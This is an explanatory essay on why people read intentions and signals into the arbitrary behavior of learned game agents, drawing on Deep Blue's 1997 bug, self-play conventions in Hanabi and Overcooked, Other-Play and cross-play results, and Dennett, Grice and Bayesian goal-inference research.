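# Reading intention and signals into the arbitrary behavior of learned agents

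## What does it mean to read a signal into an agent's arbitrary behavior?

People who play or work alongside a computer program draw conclusions from what it does, such as that it is heading for an object, warning them, or following a plan for the next ten minutes. Many of these conclusions are right. Others rest on arbitrary behavior, which either could have been different without making the program do worse in training or serves no purpose. In those cases the person has seen a hint or a plan where there was none. The problem arises mainly with learned agents, which are programs whose behavior comes from training rather than hand-written rules. Researchers can observe it well in cooperative games, where a person and an agent share one score.

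The best-known case comes from chess and predates most learned agents. In May 1997 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, began a six-game rematch against IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue. Near the end of game 1, Deep Blue was losing but could have held out for some time. On move 44 it made a rook move that lost at once, and its operators resigned after Kasparov's reply. In Foo's radio piece *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, explains that the program had been calculating a move that would prolong the game, but at the last second a bug made it play a random one. Campbell had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night trying to work out the logic of this random move.

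In a later interview, CIO's *Twenty years after Deep Blue*, Campbell traced the bug to Deep Blue's time limit for each move. If the time ran out in a certain way, Deep Blue could play at random. The engineers had seen this happen a few months earlier and thought they had fixed it, but Campbell recalled that they had fixed only four of the five ways it could occur.

Accounts differ on much of the rest. Campbell says the team repaired the bug only after game 2, but Feng-hsiung Hsu, the machine's chief designer, wrote in his book *Behind Deep Blue* that a colleague repaired it on the night of game 1. Boyd's *Did Kasparov Meet a Superior Intelligence?* gives the dramatic version of Kasparov's reaction, in which he puzzled over the move all evening, consulted his own chess computer, and decided that the apparent blunder showed how deeply Deep Blue was calculating. The statistician Nate Silver,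 whose book Boyd draws on, argued that this shook Kasparov's confidence. Kasparov then resigned game 2 in a position he could perhaps have drawn.

That last step is conjecture. Campbell suggested a similar theory when speaking to Foo, but told CIO that the effect on Kasparov was "just speculation". Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard told Foo that Kasparov considered the idea ridiculous and said the move had no impact on him. A rival explanation focuses on a different moment, in game 2. *Deep Blue's cheating move* (Silver, 2015) examines how Deep Blue declined a pawn that most programs of the time would have taken and played a much stronger move instead. Kasparov found this so hard to believe that he accused IBM of cheating. Greengard also places the psychological damage there. He says Kasparov did not look for a mistake in Deep Blue's later play because "the computer gets the benefit of the doubt".

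There is good evidence for the bug, but the night of analysis is hearsay, and nobody measured the effect on the later games. In *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, a discussion among chess programmers, Hyatt at first doubted that any random move had occurred, but changed his mind when another contributor quoted Hsu's book. According to a third contributor, Hyatt had earlier suggested that the rook move might have been the best one Deep Blue could find, which would have implied an extraordinarily deep search. If that report is accurate, an expert on chess programs independently reached much the same interpretation that Boyd attributes to Kasparov.

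Deep Blue was not a learned agent in the sense used here. It searched through enormous numbers of possible continuations and scored the resulting positions with about 8,000 patterns wired into its chips. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006), Campbell says the team gave those patterns values "off the top of our head", watched the machine play, and adjusted them. Boyd adds that algorithms calibrated the program on a large collection of master games, so data played some part. The random move came from a programming error, not from training. Still, a person facing a learned agent is in the same situation as Deep Blue's opponent, who saw only the move and had to guess what produced it.

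### Some terms

Most of the agents relevant here are trained by reinforcement learning. A program acts, at first more or less at random, and receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well things went. It then adjusts itself to make actions followed by high reward more likely, and repeats this over many games. An action that doesn't affect the reward can by chance remain after training.

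In a game with partners, an agent needs others to practice with, and copies of itself are the easiest to get. Training or testing an agent with these copies is called self-play. Copies that practice together tend to develop conventions, which are shared ways of acting or signaling that work only because both partners follow them. Driving on the right is a convention, and driving on the left would work equally well if everyone did it. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Hanabi Challenge* that "convention" is only a convenient abstraction when applied to a learned agent. Training produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and the policy need not contain an explicit list of agreements.

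The person has a mental model of the agent, which consists of working beliefs about what it can do, what it wants and how it will act next. If Greengard is right that Kasparov believed Deep Blue would not overlook a draw, that belief was part of his mental model. Misattribution, the error at issue, means crediting a move with a purpose, message or strategy that did not produce it.

### Two games

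Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, in which players see their partners' cards but not their own. With two players, each holds five cards. The deck has 50 cards in five colors, and each color has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per color, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for every card on the stacks, so the maximum is 25.

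On each turn a player does one of three things:

- **Give a hint.** The player names a color or a rank and points out all the partner's cards that match it. This costs one of the team's eight hint tokens.
- **Discard a card.** This recovers a token, as long as the team has fewer than eight, and the player draws a replacement.
- **Play a card.** If it is the next card its stack needs, it goes on the stack. If not, the team loses the card and one of its three lives.

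Under the published rules, the third mistake ends the game with a score of 0, although Bard and colleagues note that much of the earlier research scored these games by the number of cards already played. Otherwise the game ends when all five stacks are complete, or when the deck has run out and everyone has taken one last turn.

Hints are scarce by design. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 in a game, which is too few to identify every card it needs by both color and rank. Players therefore have to infer more from a hint than it states. Suppose your partner points to your one red card and says nothing about its rank. You do not know that it is a red 1, but your partner used a token on it when other hints were available, and would have had little reason to do so unless you could play it. According to Bard and colleagues, even beginners reason like this in their first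 game and confidently play cards that they can only partly identify. This is their observation of how people play, and they concede that it is hard to quantify.

Overcooked is a video game in which players run a kitchen together. Researchers use a simplified version with two cooks on a small grid of floor tiles and counters. The cooks carry ingredients to a pot (three onions make a soup), wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and take it to a serving counter. Each delivery adds to a shared score, and time is limited. A player can step in four directions, stand still, or use whatever is in front of them. The cooks cannot walk through each other, so in a narrow kitchen one often has to give way.

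Both players see the whole kitchen, so unlike in Hanabi, nothing about the current state of the game is hidden. But neither player knows what the other is about to do, and they can't send messages to ask. A player who wants to know whether the partner will fetch the next dish has to judge from how the partner moves.

### Purpose, communication and strategy

People can misread an agent's move in at least three ways. These are worth distinguishing because a different fact about the agent would make each reading true.

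A person may read a purpose into an agent's behavior. In Overcooked, for example, the agent's cook walks to the left-hand pot and stops in front of it. The human player concludes that the agent means to fill that pot and takes an onion to the other one. This reading is correct if the cook went there because of the pot's location, so that it would have gone elsewhere had the pot been elsewhere. It is wrong if the cook ended up on that tile only because standing there didn't reduce its reward in training.

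A person can read an agent's action as communication, thinking "it is telling me to play this card." In Hanabi, for example, the agent points out a single red card in the human's hand, and the human takes this as an instruction. This reading is correct only if the agent chose the hint for its effect on what the partner would believe or do, not just to serve some goal, and if that effect is the one the partner has in mind. The reading can fail in two ways. The hint may have carried no message beyond its literal content, perhaps because all the available actions looked equally good to the agent. Or it may have carried a message under a convention that the agent shares only with its training copies. A human partner who sees only the hint cannot tell these two cases apart. People can also misread the absence of a hint. Bard and colleagues observe that once a convention says when players give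 a certain signal, its absence is informative too. A player who gets no warning about an old card may decide that it is safe to discard.

A human can read a strategy into an agent's arbitrary behavior. For example, when an agent discards three turns in a row while five hint tokens sit unused, the human may infer that it is saving them for the difficult end of the game. This is a claim about a whole stretch of play, and it is true only if the later need for hints influenced the earlier discards. An agent that discards whenever its policy happens to favor discarding will look the same for those three turns. In Boyd's account, Kasparov made the same kind of inference when he took a random rook move to be the result of a very long calculation.

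People can misread a move even when it is not random. Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014) quotes Kasparov, who wrote after the 1997 match that Deep Blue had shown "a very human sense of danger". He was describing its strong play in game 2, where it passed up an immediate advantage. Hyatt published the machine's log for move 37 of that game. Up to a search depth of ten, the tempting queen move scored best, at 55 hundredths of a pawn. One level deeper, its score fell to 32 and a quiet bishop move scored 37, so the program played the bishop move. The reason for the move was ordinary, and nothing in the log requires a sense of danger. Learned agents make both moves that have ordinary reasons and moves that are arbitrary. The arbitrary ones are harder to deal with because the person is looking for a reason that does not exist.

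### The opposite error

Observers can also dismiss a meaningful move as a mistake. The standard example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, in March 2016. AlphaGo, a Go program from DeepMind, had trained on human games and then through self-play. It placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would not normally play at that stage, and expert commentators at first suspected an error. DeepMind later said that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human choosing the move at about one in ten thousand. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to regard the move as one of the finest of the match.

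Deep Blue's builders made this error. Campbell told the Computer History Museum that the team would often get upset about a move, assume it was a bug, investigate at length, and find that any other move would have lost or made the position significantly worse. He said that as the programs improved, a strange move was almost always a good one.

This makes Kasparov's supposed mistake look more reasonable. If nearly all of an opponent's odd moves have a reason, it is sensible to look for the reason, even though doing so will mislead you on the rare occasion when the cause is a bug. Someone who never reads anything into odd moves will avoid Kasparov's supposed mistake but make the commentators' mistake more often. Which policy is better depends on how often the particular agent's odd moves mean something, which someone new to that agent cannot know.

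### Why cooperation raises the stakes

A chess player can choose not to interpret the opponent's moves at all. Campbell's advice is roughly to try to play reasonable moves without building a model of the computer. Some theory supports this. Bard and colleagues explain that in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy (one of a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by switching alone) is guaranteed at least a certain result, whatever the opponent does. The guarantee holds whether the opponent's move is profound or accidental.

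No such guarantee exists in Hanabi, where the value of a player's policy depends critically on the partners' policies. A hint is useful only if the partner acts on it, so the partner has to settle on a reading and risk a card on it. Suppose the red card from before is actually a 4 and the red stack has reached 1. The human trusts the hint and plays the card. The team loses the card and one of its three lives, and gets no token back. If the other red 4 is already in the discard pile, the red stack can never pass 3, and the best possible score drops from 25 to 23.

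Refusing to interpret hints also causes problems. A player who acts only on what hints literally state will hold back cards that the partner meant them to play, and the team will run short of tokens. If both players ignore everything beyond the literal, neither has a reason to start signaling. Bard and colleagues describe the extreme form of this, in which players neither communicate on purpose nor heed what others tell them, as an inferior equilibrium.

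In Overcooked, misreading the agent mostly wastes time. The human sees the agent's cook standing at the left-hand pot, assumes the agent will fill it, and goes to fetch a dish. If the cook was only standing there, the pot stays empty and there is no soup to put in the dish. Waiting to see what the cook does next also takes time, so the human usually has to act on a guess before there is much evidence for it.

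## Where does arbitrary behavior in learned agents come from?

A policy has to return an action in every situation, but the training reward determines only some of these choices. Chance determines many of the others, either during training or when the agent acts. To interpret a move, an observer needs to know whether the agent's training partner would have learned anything from it.

*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) gives an exact condition for when a hint in Hanabi conveys more than it states. Suppose a player picks one of the partner's cards at random and names its color. The partner learns only which cards have that color, because the choice of hint did not depend on anything else about the hand. If the player instead prefers to point out playable cards, the choice also depends on which cards are playable, and a partner who knows of this preference can learn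 more than the hint states. In general, a move carries information if the agent's choice of it depends on something the partner cannot see, which in Overcooked would be where the agent is going next.

### Two equally good codes

The best-studied source of arbitrary behavior is conventions that agents settle on by chance during self-play. The smallest example uses one card, which is equally likely to be playable or worthless, and two agents, a hinter and a receiver. The hinter sees the card and sends either "color" or "rank". The receiver sees only the hint and plays or discards the card. The pair scores 1 for playing a playable card or discarding a worthless one, and 0 otherwise.

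Two codes solve this game perfectly. In code A, "color" means play and "rank" means discard. In code B, the meanings are swapped.

Let p be the probability that the hinter follows code A on a given turn, and q the probability that the receiver does. Otherwise they follow code B. They succeed when they follow the same code, so their expected score is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). At the start of training both probabilities are about 0.5, so the score is also about 0.5, no better than if the receiver ignored the hints. Raising p changes the score at a rate of 2q − 1. If a few lucky games push q up to 0.51, the hinter gains slightly by raising p, which gives the receiver a reason to raise q further. The pair eventually settles on code A and scores 1.0. With different luck, it would have settled on code B and scored just as well.

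If you train many such pairs independently, about half will settle on each code, and every pair will score 1.0 in self-play. In cross-play, agents are tested with partners they did not train with, so the hinter comes from one pair and the receiver from another. If their codes match, they score 1.0. If not, the receiver plays every worthless card and discards every playable one, and they score 0. The average is 0.5, although no single pairing scores that. The hints are arbitrary, since the other code would have worked equally well, but they give the training partner all the information it needs. A human meeting one of these agents cannot tell from the first hint which code it uses.

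Researchers have studied several similar games. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, describe one in which an agent, Alice, sees a cat or a dog and signals "on" or "off", and another, Bob, guesses the animal for plus or minus 10 points. Agents score 10 with a partner who uses the same code and −10 with one who uses the other. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe robots that learn through self-play to avoid each other by swerving left or right. Robots from different training runs would crash half the time when paired. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) gives language-model agents a similar choice in a tiny version of Hanabi with two equally good conventions and a safe fallback. Larger populations can split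 into more than two groups. *ConventionPlay* (2026) found distinct clusters of policies that worked well with others in their cluster and badly with the rest.

Full Hanabi allows much stranger codes. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) examined agents trained with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then a leading self-play method. One agent hinted the fifth color to mean "discard your first card". For an agent from a separate training run, the same hint meant "play your second card". A human receiving it would probably think about the cards of that color, which neither code requires.

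Some learned codes are easier to guess. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) studied Hanabi agents trained at five levels of off-belief learning, a method that controls how much agents read into each other's moves. At the highest level, 40% of all plays were of cards whose color the partner had just hinted. Based only on the literal content of the hints and the visible cards, 41.1% of these plays should have failed, but only 0.8% did. The agents evidently took a color hint to mean "play this". When the researchers stopped both agents from responding immediately, the agents made many of the plays a turn later, and the average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07.

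Experienced human players from a community that teaches its own conventions beat the literal prediction by almost the same margin on such plays, so they would probably read these hints correctly. But they also use a convention called the finesse, where pointing to one card is an instruction to play another. The agents rarely play this way, so a human used to the finesse could mistake an agent's hint for such an instruction.

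Self-play does not always produce incompatible conventions. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), simulated drivers from five independent training runs did about as well with drivers from the other runs as with copies of themselves.

### Ties

Suppose a cook in Overcooked can reach the onions by going left and then up, or up and then left, in the same number of steps, and the reward favors neither route. Many agents always take the action to which their policy gives the highest probability. Forkel and colleagues note that two actions almost never have exactly the same probability in practice. Such an agent will therefore go left first every time if left is even slightly more probable, which can look like a deliberate preference.

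The partner can't use this habit to predict what the agent does next as long as the two are unrelated. But if the agent happens to go left first slightly more often when it is about to fetch a dish, the training partner can learn to use that difference. Training then rewards the agent for exaggerating it. A tie can become a convention this way, as a small imbalance in q did in the two-code game.

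Agents that share conventions can still face ties. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) instructs AI agents that write Hanabi policies to expect partners who follow the same published conventions but may break ties differently.

### Situations outside training

An agent trained by self-play sees only the situations that it and its copies produce. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah et al., 2025) points out that in cooperative games, agents trained this way learn to avoid their partners' weaknesses, because exposing them would lower the shared reward. The weaknesses therefore remain. A human who plays differently can easily lead the agent into an unfamiliar situation, where its policy still returns an action, but one that training never tested.

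The cat-and-dog game contains a small example. Alice can also give up 3 points to show Bob the animal, which makes signaling unnecessary. With some training settings, Alice learned to do this every time. Forkel and colleagues inferred that if Bob did receive an "on" or "off" signal, Bob would guess an animal instead of taking the safe option. This response was still part of Bob's policy, although the trained pair never used it.

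No partner ever learned to interpret an untested action, so it is not a message, but it may still have a cause that the human could discover. Suppose a human gives the second SAD agent a plain hint about a card of the fifth color. Under the agent's own convention, this hint is an instruction to play its second card. If the agent plays that card, the human sees a baffling gamble, but the agent is following an instruction the human never meant to give.

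### Randomness in the policy

Many policies assign a probability to each action and then draw one at random. Training relies on these draws, because an agent has to try actions to find out how good they are. If the agent keeps drawing after training, it will occasionally take an action that has a low probability under its own policy.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) argue in *Off-Belief Learning* that a completely random player reveals nothing about what it sees, since it takes each action equally often whatever it sees. This is very nearly true in Hanabi, but a hint must point to at least one card. A hand with few different colors and ranks therefore allows fewer legal hints, and a random player is more likely to give each of them, so any particular hint makes such hands slightly more probable. In simulations, Fukushima and colleagues found that this effect made plays fail 0.10 to 0.53 percentage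 points less often than the hints' literal content predicted. For the highest-level agents in the off-belief series, the difference was 21.7 points.

Most random policies are not uniform, however, and an action drawn at random can still carry information. For example, an agent might give a certain hint 80% of the time when a card is playable and 20% of the time when it is not. If both cases are equally likely beforehand, a card that gets the hint is 80% likely to be playable.

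### Loops and freezes

Loops and freezes follow from the same mechanics, although this is a deduction, not an experimental result. Suppose two cooks meet head-on in a narrow corridor in Overcooked, and each always takes its most probable action based only on the current positions in the kitchen. If that action is to step forward, neither can move. The positions stay the same, so both try to step forward again, and this can continue until time runs out. The repeated step carries no message, even if it looks determined. Training penalizes the loops an agent falls into with its copies, but doesn't correct those that arise only with an unfamiliar partner.

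An agent might freeze beside a full pot because in training its partner always brought the dish at that point. The pause would have indicated to the training partner whose turn it was to act, but to a human who doesn't know about this division of labor, the agent seems to have stopped working.

### No meaning, or an unknown code

We can know the source of an odd move and still be unsure whether it is meaningless or part of a code that the human doesn't know, because an agent's way of breaking ties can become a convention and the odds of its random choices can depend on hidden cards. The test is whether the agent's choice depended on something its partner could not see.

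The difference matters because a person can, in principle, learn a code. Someone who notices that a certain hint always comes before a playable card has learned something useful, even if the convention is strange. Studying a meaningless move in the same way produces only false rules. Consistency alone doesn't distinguish a code from a meaningless move, because an agent that always breaks a tie the same way is also consistent.

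### How Other-Play removes symmetric codes

Other-Play, the training method that Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, prevents agents from relying on one kind of arbitrary code. They illustrate it with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. Nine of the levers give 1 point if both players choose the same one, and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents trained together through self-play settle on one of the nine and score 1. But those nine levers differ only in their labels, so two players from different training runs who each pick one of them will match only one time in nine, for an expected score of about 0.11. The tenth lever is the better choice with a stranger because it is the only one that both players can single out.

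Other-Play trains agents to find such choices by using the game's symmetries. A symmetry is a relabeling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the equal levers. Ordinary self-play maximizes a policy's score with its partner, while Other-Play maximizes the average score after relabeling the partner's policy with a randomly chosen symmetry. In the two-code game, the relabeling swaps "color" and "rank" for one player in half the games. Codes A and B then both average 0.5, so agents have no incentive in training to adopt either.

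In Hanabi, the researchers shuffled the colors separately for each agent in every training game, so when one agent hints red, the other may see a hint about blue. This keeps the agents from giving individual colors private meanings. If only red meant "discard your first card," for example, the partner couldn't tell whether the hinter had named red. The agents can use a hint's literal content, because the hint still points to the same cards and shows that they share a color.

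Shuffling the colors, as Other-Play does, cannot disrupt a code that treats all colors alike. The worst partner for the best Other-Play agent trained without additional aids used such a code, in which every color hint meant "play your fifth card". *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) adds that agents can form overly specific conventions even in games without useful symmetries. Other-Play also requires the designer to know the symmetries beforehand, as *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) notes.

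Treutlein and colleagues found that several incompatible policies can all be optimal by Other-Play's measure, and that the method has no consistent way of choosing among them. They proved that adding a shared tie-breaking rule solves the coordination problem as originally defined. But they argued that this definition must be wrong, because the method was supposed to make it unnecessary to agree on an arbitrary rule in advance.

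### Scores between agents

Researchers commonly measure how much agents rely on arbitrary conventions by subtracting their average cross-play score from their average self-play score. In the original Other-Play experiments, Hu and colleagues trained 12 two-player Hanabi agents with each method, using four network designs and three training runs per design. SAD agents scored 23.97 out of 25 with their training partners, but 2.52 with SAD agents from other training runs. Adding Other-Play barely changed the self-play score (23.93) but raised the cross-play score to 15.32. Another group of SAD agents also had to predict whether cards were playable or safe to discard, which encouraged them to rely on literal information. They scored 17.65 in cross-play without Other-Play and 22.07 with it.

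Self-play scores alone would have hidden almost all of these differences. But the gap does not show whether two agents failed because their codes clashed or because each led the other into unfamiliar situations. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the gap of more than 8 points for basic Other-Play may reflect its incompatible optimal policies as well as imperfect training.

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, later paired a wide range of published Hanabi agents for 125 games per pairing. Their scores separate partners trained by the same method from partners built in other ways:

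| Agent | With a copy | Same method, different agent | Other methods |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Other-Play with the extra task | 23.9 | 23.0 | 16.4 |
| Any-Play with the extra task (trained for varied partners) | 23.1 | 22.0 | 16.1 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 12.5 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.2 | 23.9 | 13.5 |
| SmartBot (hand-written rules) | 23.3 | – | 10.4 |

The pool of partners included a bot that played at random, so some of the drop in the last column probably comes from weak partners rather than incompatible codes. But every agent faced much the same pool, and the ranking still changed. The level 4 off-belief agent came first with partners trained by its own method but fell behind both Other-Play and Any-Play with the other partners.

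Forkel and colleagues later nearly closed the gap in two-player Hanabi between self-play scores and cross-play scores, where agents from different training runs play together, without using Other-Play. They trained ordinary self-play agents with an entropy bonus, which rewards agents for keeping their choices random. After training, the agents always took their most probable action. With a small bonus, they scored 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play. With a bonus five times larger, they scored 24.48 and 24.45. In four-player games, agents trained with the small bonus scored 24.59 in self-play and 0.31 in cross-play.

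The two-code game shows why this can work. A strong enough bonus pulls p and q back toward 0.5 faster than a chance imbalance can grow, so the pair doesn't settle on either code. But this also keeps the pair from learning to communicate. In Yokai, another cooperative game, the gap closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn effectively.

### Why agents' scores say little about human readers

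Suppose a quirk in the training program gives "color" a slight initial advantage as the signal for playing a card. Every run of the two-code game will then end in code A, and cross-play between runs will be a perfect 1.0. A human who has never seen the program still can't know what "color" means. High cross-play shows that the agents share a code, but they may share it only because they were trained the same way.

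Varying the implementation makes the test somewhat harder. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 implementations of Other-Play in Yokai. Agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from a different one. This is good evidence that the implementation details that varied don't matter much in Yokai. But all the agents used Other-Play on top of the same basic learning algorithm, and none of the partners was human.

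Agents can also score well without relying much on a shared code. The level 1 off-belief agents use almost entirely literal information and score above 21 with one another. A team's score therefore doesn't show how much its players inferred from each other's choices, or whether a person would infer the same things.

The available comparisons with people support this caution. Hu and colleagues tested the self-play agent with 20 board-game players. It averaged 20.99 points with agents from other training runs, but only 9.15 with the humans. SmartBot, which uses common human conventions, did poorly with unfamiliar agents in the table above. Yet *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) found that people clearly preferred SmartBot to an Other-Play agent.

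## How do people work out what a move means, and where does the inference fail?

A person sees a partner's hint or step but not the reason for it. To get from "my partner pointed at this card" to "I should play it", the person has to assume something about how the partner chooses moves. Philosophers and psychologists have described this assumption in different ways, but it is always roughly that the partner is acting sensibly toward some purpose. This is usually true of human partners but sometimes false of a learned agent, whose moves can look the same either way.

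### Treating a machine as rational

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) used a chess computer to distinguish three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, you calculate the next move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, which is possible in principle but not feasible in practice. From the design stance, you use your knowledge of the program and assume it runs properly. From the intentional stance, you ignore the workings and expect the move that would be most rational given the machine's goals and information. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope was to treat the machine rather like an intelligent human.

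Taking the intentional stance toward a machine doesn't require believing that it has a mind. Dennett regarded the stance as a practical choice that anyone can drop at will. Someone who says an Overcooked agent "wants" to fill a pot may still understand what a computer program is.

Predictions from the intentional stance assume that the machine works as designed and that its design is optimal for its goals. The bug in Deep Blue violated the first assumption, and a learned agent may violate the second in situations that never came up in training. Dennett acknowledged that the stance also gives no good prediction when goals and information don't dictate a single best move. For the same reason, observers can't learn anything about an agent's goal from its choice between two equally short routes.

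Dennett imagined landing on a planet full of unfamiliar creatures. If natural selection had shaped them, a visitor could assume that they respond sensibly to common events around them, and could start attributing beliefs and desires to them. Training gives similar grounds for taking the intentional stance toward a learned agent, although this extension is not Dennett's. But those grounds cover only behavior that affected the reward. You can reasonably expect an agent trained to cook to bring onions to pots, but not to have a reason for every pause and turn along the way, and you can't tell from the screen which kind of behavior you are watching.

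Dennett also wrote that when a prediction fails, people first revise their assumptions about what the other party knows ("he must not have heard") or wants, and only later question whether it is rational. This is sensible with people, since someone who ignores a question probably didn't hear it. But when an agent's move is arbitrary, the same habit replaces one misattribution with another. For example, an observer who thought the cook was going to fill a pot, then sees it walk away, concludes that it noticed a more urgent job.

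### What a hint implies

Unlike Dennett's chess player, who wants to predict an opponent, a Hanabi player wants to know what a partner meant. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) gives the standard account of how people convey more than they literally say. In its opening example, A asks how a friend is getting on in a new job at a bank, and B replies that he's doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. B has not said that the friend is dishonest, but A can work out that B thinks he might be. Grice called this an implicature, which is roughly what a listener concludes from a speaker's choice of one message over another.

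A can draw the conclusion only by assuming that B is cooperating, which for Grice means contributing what the shared purpose of the exchange requires at that point. He spelled this out in four groups of maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more (quantity), say only what they believe and have evidence for (quality), be relevant (relation), and be clear (manner). When a remark seems to break a maxim, the listener looks for something the speaker might have in mind that would make it cooperative.

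Grice saw talk as one kind of rational action, and he gave examples that involve no speech. If you are helping me mend a car and I need four screws, I expect you to hand me four, not two or six. If I am mixing a cake, I don't expect you to hand me an oven cloth, though I might want one later. These expectations carry over easily to Hanabi.

Take the single red card from earlier. Following Grice's steps, the player reasons that:

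1. My partner has told me that this card is red.
2. I have no reason to think my partner has stopped cooperating.
3. Spending a token on this makes sense only if my partner thinks I can play the card.
4. My partner knows that I can work this out, and has done nothing to stop me.
5. So my partner means me to play it.

The first step, that the card is red, is true regardless of who the partner is. The other steps are about the partner, and any of them may be false if the partner is a learned agent. As Grice points out, what someone says can be true while what they implicate is false.

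He also described how a cooperative speaker can mislead listeners by accident. If they receive more information than they need, they may think the extra was included for a particular reason. Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba, in *An Intentional AI for Hanabi*, apply this to the hints of earlier programs. Suppose a player holds four red cards, none of them playable. Naming red conveys a lot of information, and a program that plays only cards it is certain about can use all of it. They argue that a human will probably consider things like the order in which the cards were drawn and conclude that one of the four is playable. They therefore built an agent that gives hints only about cards the partner should act on. They did not count how often people misread hints about other cards.

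In conversation, people can prevent such mistakes in ways that Hanabi doesn't allow. A speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a few words, or can openly decline to cooperate ("my lips are sealed"). An agent restricted to naming colors and ranks cannot add that it meant the hint literally. Even with a fully cooperative partner, Grice notes, several explanations may fit a remark equally well, so the remark implicates only that one or another of them is true. A Hanabi player still has to choose one reading of a hint, which might mean "play this" or "whatever you do, keep this".

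### Reasoning backward from an action to a goal

Dennett later summarized his method as a series of steps, which *Re-imaging the intentional stance* (Abu-Akel, Apperly and colleagues, 2020) quotes when introducing an experiment with opponents that secretly moved at random. You decide to treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. To interpret a move, you reason in the opposite direction, from the action back to the goal.

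Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this reversal into a calculation based on Bayes' rule:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability the observer gave to a goal before seeing the action. P(action | goal) is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with that goal would take this action. P(goal | action) is the posterior, the probability of the goal after the observer sees the action. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies likelihood by prior for each possible goal, then divides each result by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1. The calculation takes the surroundings, such as the walls of a maze or the layout of a kitchen, as given.

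The likelihood comes from a model of how agents choose. Baker and colleagues use a softmax rule, under which better actions are more probable but worse ones remain possible:

P(action | goal) = exp(β × V(action, goal)) ÷ Σ exp(β × V(a, goal))

Here V(action, goal) is the value of the action to an agent with that goal. In a maze, it is minus the expected length of the trip, so shorter trips have higher values. exp is the exponential function, and Σ sums over every available action a. The number β measures how reliably the agent chooses well. At β = 0 the agent takes all actions equally often, and when β is large it almost always takes the best one.

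Suppose a cook stands between two pots and can step left or right, and a step the wrong way makes the trip two steps longer. If β is 1, a cook heading for the left pot steps left with probability 0.88. An observer who assumes this and starts out thinking the pots equally likely is 88% sure of the left pot after one step to the left and 98% sure after two. If the steps were arbitrary, the observer should have set β to 0 and would still be at 50%.

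People's judgments follow this kind of calculation closely. In the 2009 experiments, 16 participants watched a dot move through a maze with three marked goals and rated at various points how likely each goal was. When the dot went around a wall that had a gap in it, they gave a lower rating to a goal that was easier to reach through the gap. They inferred this from a move the dot did not make, as Hanabi players draw conclusions from hints their partners do not give.

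*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to what an agent believes and sees. In one scenario, a hungry student walks past a Korean food truck, looks around the corner of a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants concluded that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find the Mexican truck around the corner, though no Mexican truck appears in the scene. Across 73 scenarios, the model's predictions correlated with average human ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs.

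The inference about the student is clever, and it is correct if he walks for reasons. If a program had moved the figure at random, participants would still have invented a favorite food and a mistaken belief to explain the walk. The experiments cannot show how people handle random movement. In 2009 the instructions described the dots as intelligent aliens, each moving toward a goal. In 2017 the researchers excluded five of their 78 scenarios from the analysis because the behavior was inconsistent with a rational agent. Both choices make sense for studying ordinary goal inference, but they leave untested the assumption that the agent moves for reasons, which fails with learned agents.

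### Why people don't explain every detour

An observer can invent a goal to fit any path. Baker and colleagues raise this problem with the example of someone who strays from the direct route home. The person may have wanted to stop at the market, and in principle any random deviation can be explained this way. Bayes' rule provides some protection, because a more elaborate set of goals fits the path better but starts with a lower prior. Explaining a small detour doesn't improve the fit enough to make up for that.

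Participants in another of the 2009 experiments behaved as if they applied this penalty. They saw a figure reach a goal by various paths and then judged which route it would take from a new starting point. If the earlier detours had been long, they expected the figure to pass through the same midpoint again, and this expectation grew as it kept going through that point from different starting positions. They didn't form this expectation when an obstacle explained the paths or when the paths shared no midpoint. The predictions of the model with subgoals had a 0.96 correlation with their ratings.

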